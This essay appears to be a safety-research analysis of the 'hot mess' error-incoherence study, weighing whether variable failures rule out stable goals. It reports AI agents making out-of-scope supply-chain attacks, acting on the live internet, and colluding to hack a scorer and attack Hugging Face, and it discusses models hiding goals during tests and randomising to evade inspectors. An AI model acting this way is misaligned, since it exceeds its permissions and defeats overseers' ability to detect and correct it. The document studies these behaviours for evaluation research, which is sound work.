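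In the revised summary of their study, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". They conclude that larger models don't reliably have lower error-incoherence, and the results for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 support this. But a caption in the same summary still describes larger and more intelligent systems as "often more incoherent in their errors", a stronger claim that fits those results less well. The clearest rises were in the optimiser task and the 2023 survey of opinions about coherence, neither of which measured how a language model's answers vary when someone repeats a question.

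### Do strong models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models give the same wrong answers. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one from the company Hugging Face that covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and one called Helm that covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both models got wrong.

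On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. The regression fitted to the Helm data predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of their shared errors, rising to about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face questions, the predicted rise was smaller, from about 40% to 45%.

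Accurate models also agree more often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure of similarity:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.147 / 0.347, or 0.42. When models report probabilities for the options, the measure uses those instead of single answers.

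Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. On two collections of difficult questions, similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain most of this trend. Strong models may fail only on hard questions, where they may all choose the same wrong option, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Errors in the answer keys could explain some of the trend, because strong models that all gave the true answer would appear to share an error.

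### Agreement between models and agreement between samples

These results may seem to contradict the claim that larger models become more incoherent, but they concern a different quantity. For one question, let p[k] be the probability that one model gives answer k, and q[k] the probability that another model does:

Agreement between two samples of the first model = Σ p[k]²

Agreement between one sample from each model = Σ p[k] q[k]

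| First model | Second model | Two samples of the same model agree | One sample from each model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always B | 100% | 0% |
| Always B | Always B | 100% | 100% |
| A or B equally often | A or B equally often | 50% | 50% |

Two models can be perfectly consistent and never agree, as in the top row. The reverse is impossible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result in algebra:

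Σ p[k] q[k] ≤ √(Σ p[k]² × Σ q[k]²)

If two models agree with each other 90% of the time, at least one of them must agree with itself at least 90% of the time when asked the same question again. High agreement between models is therefore indirect evidence of consistent answers. But this rule applies to agreement across all answers, while Kim and colleagues report rates for questions that both models got wrong. The rule doesn't carry over exactly to those rates, because the questions that two different models both get wrong differ from the questions that one model gets wrong twice. Each model in their data also answered each question only once, so we can't tell from the data how often a model would repeat its own mistake.

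*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both quantities on the same questions, which asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Extreme quantities can inflate such correlations, but the gap appeared in all four versions of the experiment. Some of each model's repeated error was therefore specific to that model, and much of the rest was shared with the other models.

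The shared error severely limited the benefit of combining models. If the 15 models' biases had been independent, averaging their estimates would have reduced the bias by a factor of about 3.9. In the main version, averaging didn't reduce the bias at all.

Recent frontier models also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families judge pairs of responses. On RewardBench, a test of such judgements, they were more accurate than open-weight models but shared more of their errors with one another. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, about the same as between different Gemini models, and 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one. On a safety test, the frontier models were hardly more accurate than the open-weight ones. A group of GPT, Claude and Grok models still had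 more strongly correlated errors than the open-weight group, but a group of Gemini models did not differ much from it. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the shared errors, and the experiment didn't identify their cause.

### Repeated runs of newer models

There is less evidence on how consistently newer models repeat their own mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models that can interpret images, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3, on a path-following task where each answer is a sequence of eight colours. Every model saw 300 images three times. When two runs of a model failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42% (Kimi K3) and 74% (GLM-4.6V) of the time. With so many possible sequences, chance matches would be rare, so a large part of the error must be systematic. These percentages may understate the repetition,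 because two wrong sequences count as different if they differ in a single colour.

That study doesn't compare sizes within a family, and its models make visual errors, which may be more repeatable than mistakes in a long argument. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) involves more reasoning. AI agents analysed each simulated dataset three times, reaching a yes-or-no conclusion each time. The table shows how often all three conclusions matched for Qwen3-32B and three newer models, which the study calls Opus, Sol and Terra.

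| Data | Opus | Sol | Terra | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real effect | 80% | 85% | 70% | 45% |
| Weak real effect | 85% | 70% | 70% | 15% |

Three random guesses between two answers would all agree 25% of the time. Qwen3-32B's answers all agreed on 3 of 20 datasets (15%), which is compatible with guessing given so small a sample. The newer models' answers varied far less, but these figures include correct conclusions as well as wrong ones, so they don't show whether variance made up more or less of the newer models' remaining error.

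The experimental design in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) could help answer that question. Each model answers every GPQA Diamond question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models and 10 pairs for each model on its own. One experiment can therefore measure both how often models share mistakes and how often each repeats its own. Researchers could apply this design to several sizes of a current model family and use a model from outside the family to group the questions by difficulty, so that the largest model's own uncertainty wouldn't determine which questions count as hardest.

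## Can a system with a stable goal fail inconsistently?

A system with a stable goal can fail inconsistently, because its goal is only one of the things that determine how a run ends. Variation between runs therefore can't prove that a system has no goal, though it can be evidence against some kinds of goal.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems will probably fail at complex tasks "in inconsistent ways that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". Set out as an argument, the reasoning is:

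1. A model's failures vary from run to run.
2. A system that pursued a stable goal would produce consistent outcomes.
3. So the model's failures do not come from the pursuit of a stable goal.

The measurements support the first premise, at least for long tasks. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the experiments still don't establish the conclusion, because something unrelated to the models could produce the same results.

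The second premise is weaker. An archer with an unsteady hand who always aims at the bullseye has a stable goal, but her arrows land all around it. If they centre on the bullseye, all of her error is variance. A model that pursues the *right* goal clumsily would fail in the same way. The premise is plausible only for a system that pursues a *wrong* goal competently, which is also the case that worries safety researchers.

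The word "goal" is also loose. In his 2023 survey, Sohl-Dickstein described coherence to the raters as behaviour that fits one of three descriptions: it fits a single fixed measure of what is best, it fits a self-consistent set of goals, or it isn't self-undermining. Error-incoherence doesn't directly measure any of these. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed out that behaviour can fit one description but not another. Someone may pursue many unrelated interests well, whereas repeatedly making and abandoning the same commitment is self-defeating.

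### Pursuing a goal in only some runs

Suppose a model deletes its activity log against instructions in 20% of its runs and does its job properly in the other 80%. On a pass-or-fail score, the variance share equals the proportion of good runs, here 0.8. The failures are therefore variance-dominated, even though every bad run has the same harmful result.

A more detailed score that also records what went wrong in each bad run hardly helps. The Brier share stays at 0.80 when all the bad runs do the same thing, and rises only to about 0.90 when each does something different. Most of the share comes from the 80% of runs in which nothing went wrong.

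If the model deleted its log in only 1% of runs, variance's share of the error would be 0.99, but an operator running it 1,000 times a day should still expect about ten deleted logs a day.

Tests of recent models have found intermittent behaviour of this kind. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

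If all the runs were repeats of one task, Astra's variance share would be 0.71 and Sol's 0.94. Sol would look more incoherent than Astra only because it attacked less often. If the runs covered several scenarios, the shares could be lower, and a model that always attacked in some scenarios and never in the others would have a share of 0.

The attack rate alone doesn't show that Astra had a stable goal of its own. The model often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, so some of the variation may come from how it interpreted this ambiguous reply.

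A general inability to stay on task seems a less likely explanation for Astra's intermittent, unrequested attacks. In another AISI test, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra reached its assigned goal in every completed run, and its median run took 42.6 hours. The tests were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

Sohl-Dickstein argues that low bias with high variance would be much better, because any goal the model wasn't trained to pursue would then vary across copies of the model and over time. That is true if the bad runs pursue different goals. But if 20% of 1,000 copies working at once pursue the same wrong goal, that goal is consistent across 200 copies.

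### Pursuing one goal by different means

An agent can also have the same aim in every run but pursue it in different ways. Imagine a coding agent that wants to delay a project and breaks one of its four features each time, chosen arbitrarily. Over many runs, each feature fails a quarter of the time. The variance share then depends on what the researcher records:

| What the researcher records | Bias² | Variance | Variance / Error |
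|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each feature works | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Whether the project is on time | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's behaviour is the same in both rows. The unit tests in SWE-bench are similar to the first row, because they record which parts of a program work, not what the agent was trying to do. Embeddings have the same limitation, so an agent that always steers customers towards one product, but with a new argument each time, would have high embedding variance.

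Sohl-Dickstein says that an AI hiding a wrong goal would have bias-dominated failures, since it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers did not want. That holds if researchers measure that outcome, but they may need to suspect the goal already to know which outcome to measure. In his 2023 essay, he acknowledged a related problem, that purposeful actions can look incoherent to people who don't understand them.

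In an AISI exercise in July 2026, AI agents used unsanctioned means to pursue an assigned goal. AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

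OpenAI reports that Sol took two such actions, both while trying to retrieve the item it had been told to find. Sol's conduct would look erratic if it were scored on staying within scope, but in both actions Sol was pursuing the goal AISI had assigned. The agents had no explicit rules for using the open internet, and AISI thinks this may have contributed.

This problem affects some of the central study's results more than others. On GPQA the answer is itself the outcome, so a model has little room to reach the same outcome in different ways. It has much more room in the software repairs and the open-ended safety replies.

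### Choosing at random on purpose

Sometimes the best way to reach a goal is to be unpredictable. A footballer who always shoots penalties to the left is easy to stop, so a good player varies the side. A record of the player's shots would show high variance in direction, even though the player is trying to score every time.

In game theory, a plan that assigns a probability to each move is a *mixed strategy*. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that the study's measure would count any player who uses a mixed strategy as heavily incoherent, no matter how well they played. The commenter added that variety has other uses, such as exploration and creative writing.

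A mixed strategy can even produce the 20% rate in the earlier example. Suppose that an agent gains by breaking a rule, loses if it is caught, and faces an inspector who can check any run. An inspection costs the inspector 1, and catching a violation is worth 5. If the agent breaks the rule with probability q, then:

Average gain from an inspection = 5q − 1

When q is above 0.2, the inspector gains by checking every run, so the agent always gets caught. When q is below 0.2, the inspector does better by not checking, so the agent could break the rule more often without being caught. The two sides are in balance at q = 0.2, where the agent's variance share is 0.8 even though its goal and strategy never change.

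This is a theoretical possibility, but nothing in the central study suggests that current models do it. It also doesn't explain the GPQA results, because a model gains nothing by being unpredictable on a science question. It matters more when a model interacts with people or software that monitor it.

### Behaving well during the test

A system might also pursue a wrong goal only when it believes no one is testing it. Suppose that during a test, such a system answers each two-option question wrong by accident 3% of the time. Its variance share is 0.97. After release, it pursues the wrong goal at every opportunity, and its failures are nearly all bias. The test accurately measured the system's accidental errors but didn't detect its goal.

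RobertM said that *The Hot Mess of AI* "basically assumes away" such systems. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that their failures are a clear case of bias. His answer is about how they would fail once they act on their goal, while RobertM's objection is about what researchers would measure before then. Sohl-Dickstein himself wrote in his 2023 essay that a subtly misaligned and very coherent AI might seem cooperative until its objective conflicted with human interests.

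AISI described a related weakness as the main limitation of its Astra results. The model may have noticed signs that its environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. Such awareness could make a model behave better or worse.

Results also depend on the choice of test. OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, while in AISI's simulation Astra attacked out-of-scope software more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings may be correct for the situations tested, but they are not enough to predict how Astra would behave in a different one.

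Good behaviour in tests can still be evidence of good goals if the tests would probably have exposed bad ones. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic argued in an April 2026 risk assessment that it would likely have detected coherent misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview. The strength of that argument depends on how well the assessment can catch a model that conceals its aims, which a variance share from the same tests can't measure.

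### Consistent errors without a wrong goal

A model with a wrong goal can still fail inconsistently. Consistent failures also don't prove that a model has a wrong goal, since a model that has only learned a wrong date will repeat that mistake.

RobertM distinguished a lack of ability from a lack of propensity, or inclination. Sohl-Dickstein found this confusing, because a propensity is only a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a lack of ability can cause such a tendency. He asked whether RobertM meant intention.

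The distinction between errors caused by ignorance and errors caused by a wrong goal is still useful if we define it by what corrects the error. If a model makes a mistake because it doesn't know the date, telling it the date should fix the mistake. More information shouldn't fix an error caused by a wrong goal, because the model already knows what its developers want.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias differently. The first part is the average gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. The researchers believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which would put almost all of the measured bias in the first. But the first part includes false beliefs and missing skills as well as wrong goals.

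### Variance as evidence against a wrong goal

The best defence of the inference treats variance as evidence rather than proof, and comes from the commenter who also defended the optimiser experiment, apparently David Johnston. He starts from a worry associated with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a model would be good at achieving almost anything, including things its developers never wanted.

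The commenter argued that this model would usually fail consistently. It could work out the best way to reach its goal, so it would have no reason to vary its behaviour unless randomness worked at least as well. If a model is less capable relative to its goals, its failures are more likely to be mistakes, which could be random or depend on trivial details of the prompt. High variance with low bias is therefore evidence against the worrying kind of model. The commenter thought the direction of this evidence was fairly clear but its strength was not, and later called the evidence "extremely weak".

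Bayes' rule shows what the strength depends on:

New odds of a wrong goal = old odds × P(V | wrong goal) / P(V | no wrong goal)

V is the finding that a model's failures are dominated by variance, and P(V | wrong goal) is the probability of that finding if the model has a wrong goal. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose the probability that a model has a wrong goal is initially 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If V has a probability of 0.1 for a model with a wrong goal and 0.6 for one without, the likelihood ratio is 1/6. Observing V therefore lowers the odds to 1 to 24 and the probability to 4%.

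This calculation assumes that nearly all models with a wrong goal fail consistently. The next table divides the same 20% among different ways of pursuing a wrong goal.

| Type of model | P(V) for this type | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong goal, only mistakes | 0.6 | 80% | 83.6% |
| Wrong goal, same result in every run | 0.1 | 8% | 1.4% |
| Wrong goal, pursued in a minority of runs | 0.9 | 3% | 4.7% |
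| Wrong goal, pursued by different means | 0.7 | 2% | 2.4% |
| Wrong goal, deliberate randomness | 0.9 | 1% | 1.6% |
| Wrong goal, hidden during tests | 0.6 | 6% | 6.3% |

The likelihood ratio is now 0.78, so the probability of a wrong goal falls only from 20% to about 16%. With a larger proportion of intermittent models, the ratio could exceed 1, and variance would then be evidence *for* a wrong goal.

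Given this evidence, the probability that the model openly pursues a wrong goal in every run drops from 8% to 1.4%. But the evidence can't distinguish a model that hides its goal from one that only makes mistakes, because P(V) is the same for both. More runs of the same test wouldn't help, because they would only measure the same mistakes more precisely.

People who disagree about the commenter's argument may disagree about how a wrong goal would affect a model's behavior. He expects schemers to have low variance. RobertM replied that, however fast bias and variance fall relative to each other, schemers could still look "incoherent" but friendly while researchers measure them. The commenter's update is justified if most wrong goals would be visible in ordinary tests, but if most would be hidden or intermittent, the measured variance should change our opinion very little.

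### Why the term changed

Part of the dispute came from the word "incoherence". Another commenter compared the study to a mistake described in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity*. A researcher invents a technical quantity, names it after a familiar human trait, and then announces discoveries about the trait. The commenter had read only the accompanying blog post, but the criticism applies wherever the name appears.

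The author who proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a better name also promised a revision, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein announced the changes to the blog post and added that the measure does not describe how consistent a model's successful runs are. He apologised for the original post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

The revision also narrowed some claims. The original heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" became "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", which concerns only errors. Hägele and colleagues also replaced a warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous with a paragraph acknowledging that their framework needs well-defined targets, which limits what they can confidently measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. This is an important concession, but the paper's conclusion still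 refers to the absence of any stable goal.

The study also did not examine consistency *within* a transcript. Suppose an agent adopts one of five unintended goals at random at the start of each run and devotes 190 of its 200 actions to it. Outcomes would vary a lot between runs, even though each transcript would show the agent steadily pursuing one goal.

The commenter who defended the inference considered a model of this kind and thought it would be unstable, because an agent that forgot what it wanted yesterday might choose a different goal today and undo its own work. This is a good argument about projects that take many sessions. Within one session, though, the transcript records what the agent has been doing, and a single session may be long enough for the agent to cause serious harm.

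### Three possible causes of inconsistent failures

A proposal of March 2026 argues that "incoherence" combines failures with three different causes, and suggests how to separate them:

- **Lost context.** The model reads an important instruction or warning early on, but after thousands of further tokens it no longer has much influence on what the model does. The test is to repeat the information just before the harmful decision.
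- **Failure to seek information.** The model could have discovered the danger with one command or one question but went ahead without checking. The test is to offer it an explicit way to ask for more information before it acts.
- **Miscalibrated values.** The model has all the relevant information, takes it into account and causes harm anyway. These would be the failures that remain after both tests.

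The proposal predicts that lost context causes most of the measured inconsistency, because lost context should become more common as transcripts grow, while the other two causes should stay roughly constant. It also predicts that the first two tests will resolve a large majority of failures. No one had run the tests when the proposal appeared.

The tests would need a control group. Suppose researchers collect 100 failed runs, return each to the moment before the harmful decision, and repeat the warning. If the model makes that decision only 20% of the time from that point, about 80 of the 100 would avoid it even without the warning. The researchers should therefore restart each run several times with the warning and several times without it. A third group could receive irrelevant text of the same length, to check whether any interruption helps.

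The third category is also too broad, because failures that persist in both tests could come from poor reasoning or a false belief as well as from bad values. And a reminder might improve the behaviour of a model with a wrong goal, if the reminder suggests that someone is watching. Still, the proposal has an advantage over the variance share, because it involves changing a possible cause and observing what happens.

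### How to test for a goal directly

The commenter who defended the inference mentioned an agent in a platform game that learned to move right instead of collecting a coin. It failed consistently, but we can't tell from this alone whether it was trying to reach a place on the right or only had a habit of moving that way. Three kinds of measurement could help distinguish a goal from a habit or a mistake.

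*Agreement among failures* is the probability that two failed runs of the same task served the same goal. If a model fails in 6 of 30 runs, there are 15 pairs of failures. All 15 agree if the model tried to avoid oversight in every failed run, and none agree if the six runs had unrelated problems. The pass-or-fail variance share is 0.8 in both cases. Labelers should record what the model's actions were meant to achieve, because very different actions can serve similar goals. They should not know which goal the researchers suspect.

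*Persistence past obstacles* shows whether an agent looks for another route when the first one is blocked. An agent with only a habit will probably keep running into a wall, while an agent that is trying to get somewhere may climb over it or look for a way around. AISI saw this persistence when Astra pursued its assigned goal on the simulated network, since the models devised new techniques when they met obstacles. Researchers could apply the same test to unrequested behaviour in a secure simulation.

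Researchers could test whether a suspected goal influences a model's behaviour by giving it two versions of a task that differ only in whether breaking a rule would serve that goal. If the model breaks the rule in 20% of runs when this helps and 2% when it doesn't, the goal probably influences its decisions. If the rate is 20% in both versions, a habit or misunderstanding is a more likely explanation.

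| Explanation | Failed runs serve the same end | First route blocked | Harmful action no longer useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Rarely | No systematic search for another route | Little change |
| False belief | Often | Same mistake, or the model gives up | Little change until the belief is corrected |
| Wrong goal in some runs | Usually | Model looks for another route to the same end | Behaviour becomes rarer |

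Agreement among failed runs is only weak evidence of a wrong goal, since a shared false belief also produces it. A wrong goal becomes much more plausible if the model also finds ways around obstacles and the behaviour becomes rarer when it stops being useful. Even then, the model might be pursuing its assigned goal by forbidden means, as Sol apparently did. Researchers can check this by removing the assigned goal and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

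AISI rewrote Astra's instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed attacks outside them. Unclear instructions therefore can't explain every attack. The result doesn't show whether Astra had a goal that the instructions ruled out or sometimes failed to apply a rule it had been given. Repeating the rule just before the decision could help separate these explanations.

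Thirty runs per task are enough for a stable average over GPQA but too few for many of these comparisons. If a model broke a rule in 6 of 30 runs when breaking it was useful and in 1 of 30 when it wasn't, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. With 100 runs per version, 20 violations against 2 would be very hard to attribute to chance.

A model that recognises any of these tests could hide its response to incentives. Researchers could check for this by making some versions of a scenario look more like a test than others while keeping the task and the incentives the same. If the model broke the rule less often in the versions that looked more like tests, its good behaviour in ordinary evaluations would be poor evidence about its goals.

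## Do these findings make accidents likelier than the pursuit of a wrong goal?

The findings are weak evidence that advanced AI will cause accidents more often than it pursues a wrong goal. They come from tests with clear targets, whereas in a serious incident in July 2026, AI agents pursued a passing score in ways their developer never intended.

Hägele and colleagues forecast that AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They conclude that research on reward hacking and goal misspecification deserves relatively more attention.

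*Goal misspecification* is a mismatch between the objective developers train a system on and the outcome they want. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. Suppose a company rewards a cleaning robot for every piece of litter it picks up. The objective is misspecified because the company wants a clean floor. A robot that tips out its own bin and picks up the same litter again is hacking the reward. Reward hacking can also happen when the objective is right but the software that measures success is faulty.

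The forecast covers only some wrong goals. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues contrast accidents with the coherent pursuit of goals "that were not trained for", and they warn that AI may still coherently pursue bad goals that developers did train for. So the robot with the bin wouldn't count against the forecast, even though it is perfectly consistent. This makes the forecast hard to test, since people outside a company rarely know exactly what its training rewarded.

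### How rare are optimisers?

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect accidents. A *dynamical system* is anything whose next state depends on its present one. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and every new token changes it. An optimiser is a dynamical system that keeps moving towards a fixed goal. A language model becomes an optimiser only if developers train it to, and they must also train it to have the right goal. The researchers say it isn't clear whether being an optimiser or having the right goal will prove more robust.

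They add that optimisers of a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would have no chance of being one, just as a dart has no chance of hitting a line with no thickness. The blog post makes the milder claim that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Whether the stronger claim is true depends on how exact the optimiser has to be. Take a point x that moves around a plane according to a simple rule:

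Velocity of x = M x

M is a table of four numbers. The point follows the steepest path down some landscape exactly only if two of the four numbers are equal, which almost never happens when they are drawn at random. But if the point only has to get steadily closer to the centre, about 15% of tables work when the numbers are drawn from a standard bell curve. In three dimensions about 2.5% work, and the share keeps falling quickly as dimensions are added. Approximate optimisers are therefore rare among random systems, but they don't have measure zero.

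Rarity among random systems matters little, because training is a directed search and can find systems that a random search never would. According to a rebuttal generated by Claude Opus 4.5, which RobertM included in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, so the same argument would predict that language models can't produce coherent text.

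RobertM accepted that building coherent optimisers may take considerable effort, but noted that AI companies are making that effort because they want systems that can reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. One commenter found it strange to expect less coherent systems from an industry so keen to improve its results on METR's time horizons.

These replies refute the measure-zero argument, but they don't show that training for long tasks will succeed. Grammar is easy to learn because nearly every sentence in the training data demonstrates it. Complete records of month-long projects are much scarcer, and a mistake in such a project may not show up until the end.

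The other theoretical argument, discussed earlier, is that variance builds up unless something corrects it. But bias can build up even faster. The argument also depends on correction being difficult in the real world, because a system often can't undo its actions. Agents can still correct their course without undoing anything, for example by keeping notes, checking results or handing work to another agent.

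### When the training objective is wrong

As mentioned earlier, Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts:

Bias = Bias_mesa + Bias_spec

Bias_mesa is how far the model departs from its training objective. The name comes from "mesa-optimiser", a trained model that is itself an optimiser. Bias_spec is how far the training objective departs from what the developers intended.

The researchers believe that Bias_spec was negligible in their tasks. This is plausible for science questions, where developers want correct answers and the training objective rewards them. However, the researchers worry that Bias_spec would dominate wherever the objective is poor, because variance and Bias_mesa should both shrink towards zero as models improve.

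In an invented example, developers want the answer 10, but their training objective gives the highest reward for 12. The table shows how much of two models' squared error comes from variance, measured first against 12 and then against 10.

| Model | Average answer | Variance | Variance / Error, target 12 | Variance / Error, target 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 13 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
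| More capable | 12 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The more capable model's failures are pure variance when measured against the training objective, but mostly bias when measured against what the developers wanted. A researcher who scores models with the same faulty objective used to train them would conclude that failures are becoming less systematic, when they are actually becoming more systematic.

The two parts of the bias can also cancel. A model that averages 10 has a Bias_mesa of −2 and a Bias_spec of 2, so its total bias is zero. If further training makes it better at pursuing the reward, its average will move towards 12 and its behaviour will get worse.

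Extra capability and repeated sampling can both reduce variance, but neither corrects an objective that rewards the wrong thing. This is a better argument for research on reward hacking than the variance results are. It also limits the forecast, because where the objective is poor, failures on tasks a model has mastered should be consistent, and variance should dominate mainly on tasks that are still difficult for it.

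### How the blog post changed

The first version of the blog post drew stronger conclusions than the revised one. RobertM's critique preserves the original wording.

| Subject | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the forecast | "are evidence" | "are a piece of evidence" |
| Difficult tasks | "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
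| Research priorities | "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |
| Language models | "dynamical systems, not optimizers" | "natively dynamical systems, not optimizers" |

Most of these changes are improvements. "Long" describes what the researchers measured better than "complex" does, and "natively" allows that training may turn a model into an optimiser. The measure-zero claim remains in the paper, though it was not in the passages RobertM quoted from the original post. The forecast and the example of the distracted power-plant operator are the same in both versions.

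The reasoning behind the research priorities didn't change either. The recommendation to work on reward hacking is reached by elimination, even though variance dominates the failures and the blog post places reward hacking in the bias term. If untrained goals are less of a threat, badly trained ones make up more of the remaining systematic risk. The paper's ethics statement concludes more directly that safety work should focus more on preventing unpredictable accidents.

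RobertM objected that the recommendation depends on the claim about model size, which he thought the data contradicted. His criticism of the blog post's argument is fair, but the recommendation doesn't need that claim if it rests on the split of bias.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

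Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident for METR. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by learning how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it. AI software analysed the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found an interest in the scorer in 97. It classified this as the main motive of about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive of roughly 30 others. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail.

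Much of this is consistent with a misspecified objective. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs can't be broken through the specified weakness, so an agent given one of those tasks could pass only by cheating. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that training may have reinforced the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards after doing so. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

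A poor objective doesn't explain everything the agents did. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. The real scorer didn't check how they had obtained it, so they could have submitted it and passed. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this, but the METR investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

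Other features look like the coordinated pursuit of a goal. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, most of them on three ways to make cheating look legitimate: replacing the practice program, altering transcripts and tampering with the scorer. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to that agent. When one route failed, the agents looked for another. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent that refused called the attack malicious.

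There were accidental elements too. Nobody meant to set impossible tasks, and the software store wasn't designed to keep its users apart. The agents also set off their own alarms, confidently predicted system resets that didn't come, and overwrote each other's work. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Many had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. But the agents made these mistakes while pursuing a shared aim, so they don't much resemble an operator who forgets the power plant and reads poetry.

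If OpenAI's account of its training is right, the incident best fits the exception that Hägele and colleagues allowed for, in which a model coherently pursues a goal that its training encouraged. It therefore supports their advice about reward hacking more than their suggestion that AI failures may resemble industrial accidents.

Some commentators describe the Hugging Face incident, or reward hacking, simply as misalignment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that describing the incident as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. METR (2025) had already classed reward hacking in its own tests as misalignment, because the models knew that users didn't want them to cheat and did it anyway. An expert quoted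 by Fortune (2026) also called reward hacking a symptom of misalignment, in which models take the "path of least resistance" despite their rules.

The disagreement is partly about words. The same action can be both "reward hacking", which describes how an agent gets its score, and "misalignment", which describes a conflict with what people want. The forecast depends on whether the agents' aim came from training and whether it would carry over to situations without a score.

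### Why the incident has no variance share

One might try to calculate error-incoherence from the number of agents that joined the attack. On a pass-or-fail score, the share equals the proportion of runs without the failure, provided that all the runs are repeats of one task. Even with that assumption, the result depends on which agents count as runs:

| Runs counted | Proportion that attacked | Variance / Error |
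|---|---|---|
| Agents on the board for at least four hours | over 90% | under 0.10 |
| All agents that used the board | about 58% | about 0.42 |
| All agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% | 0.97 |

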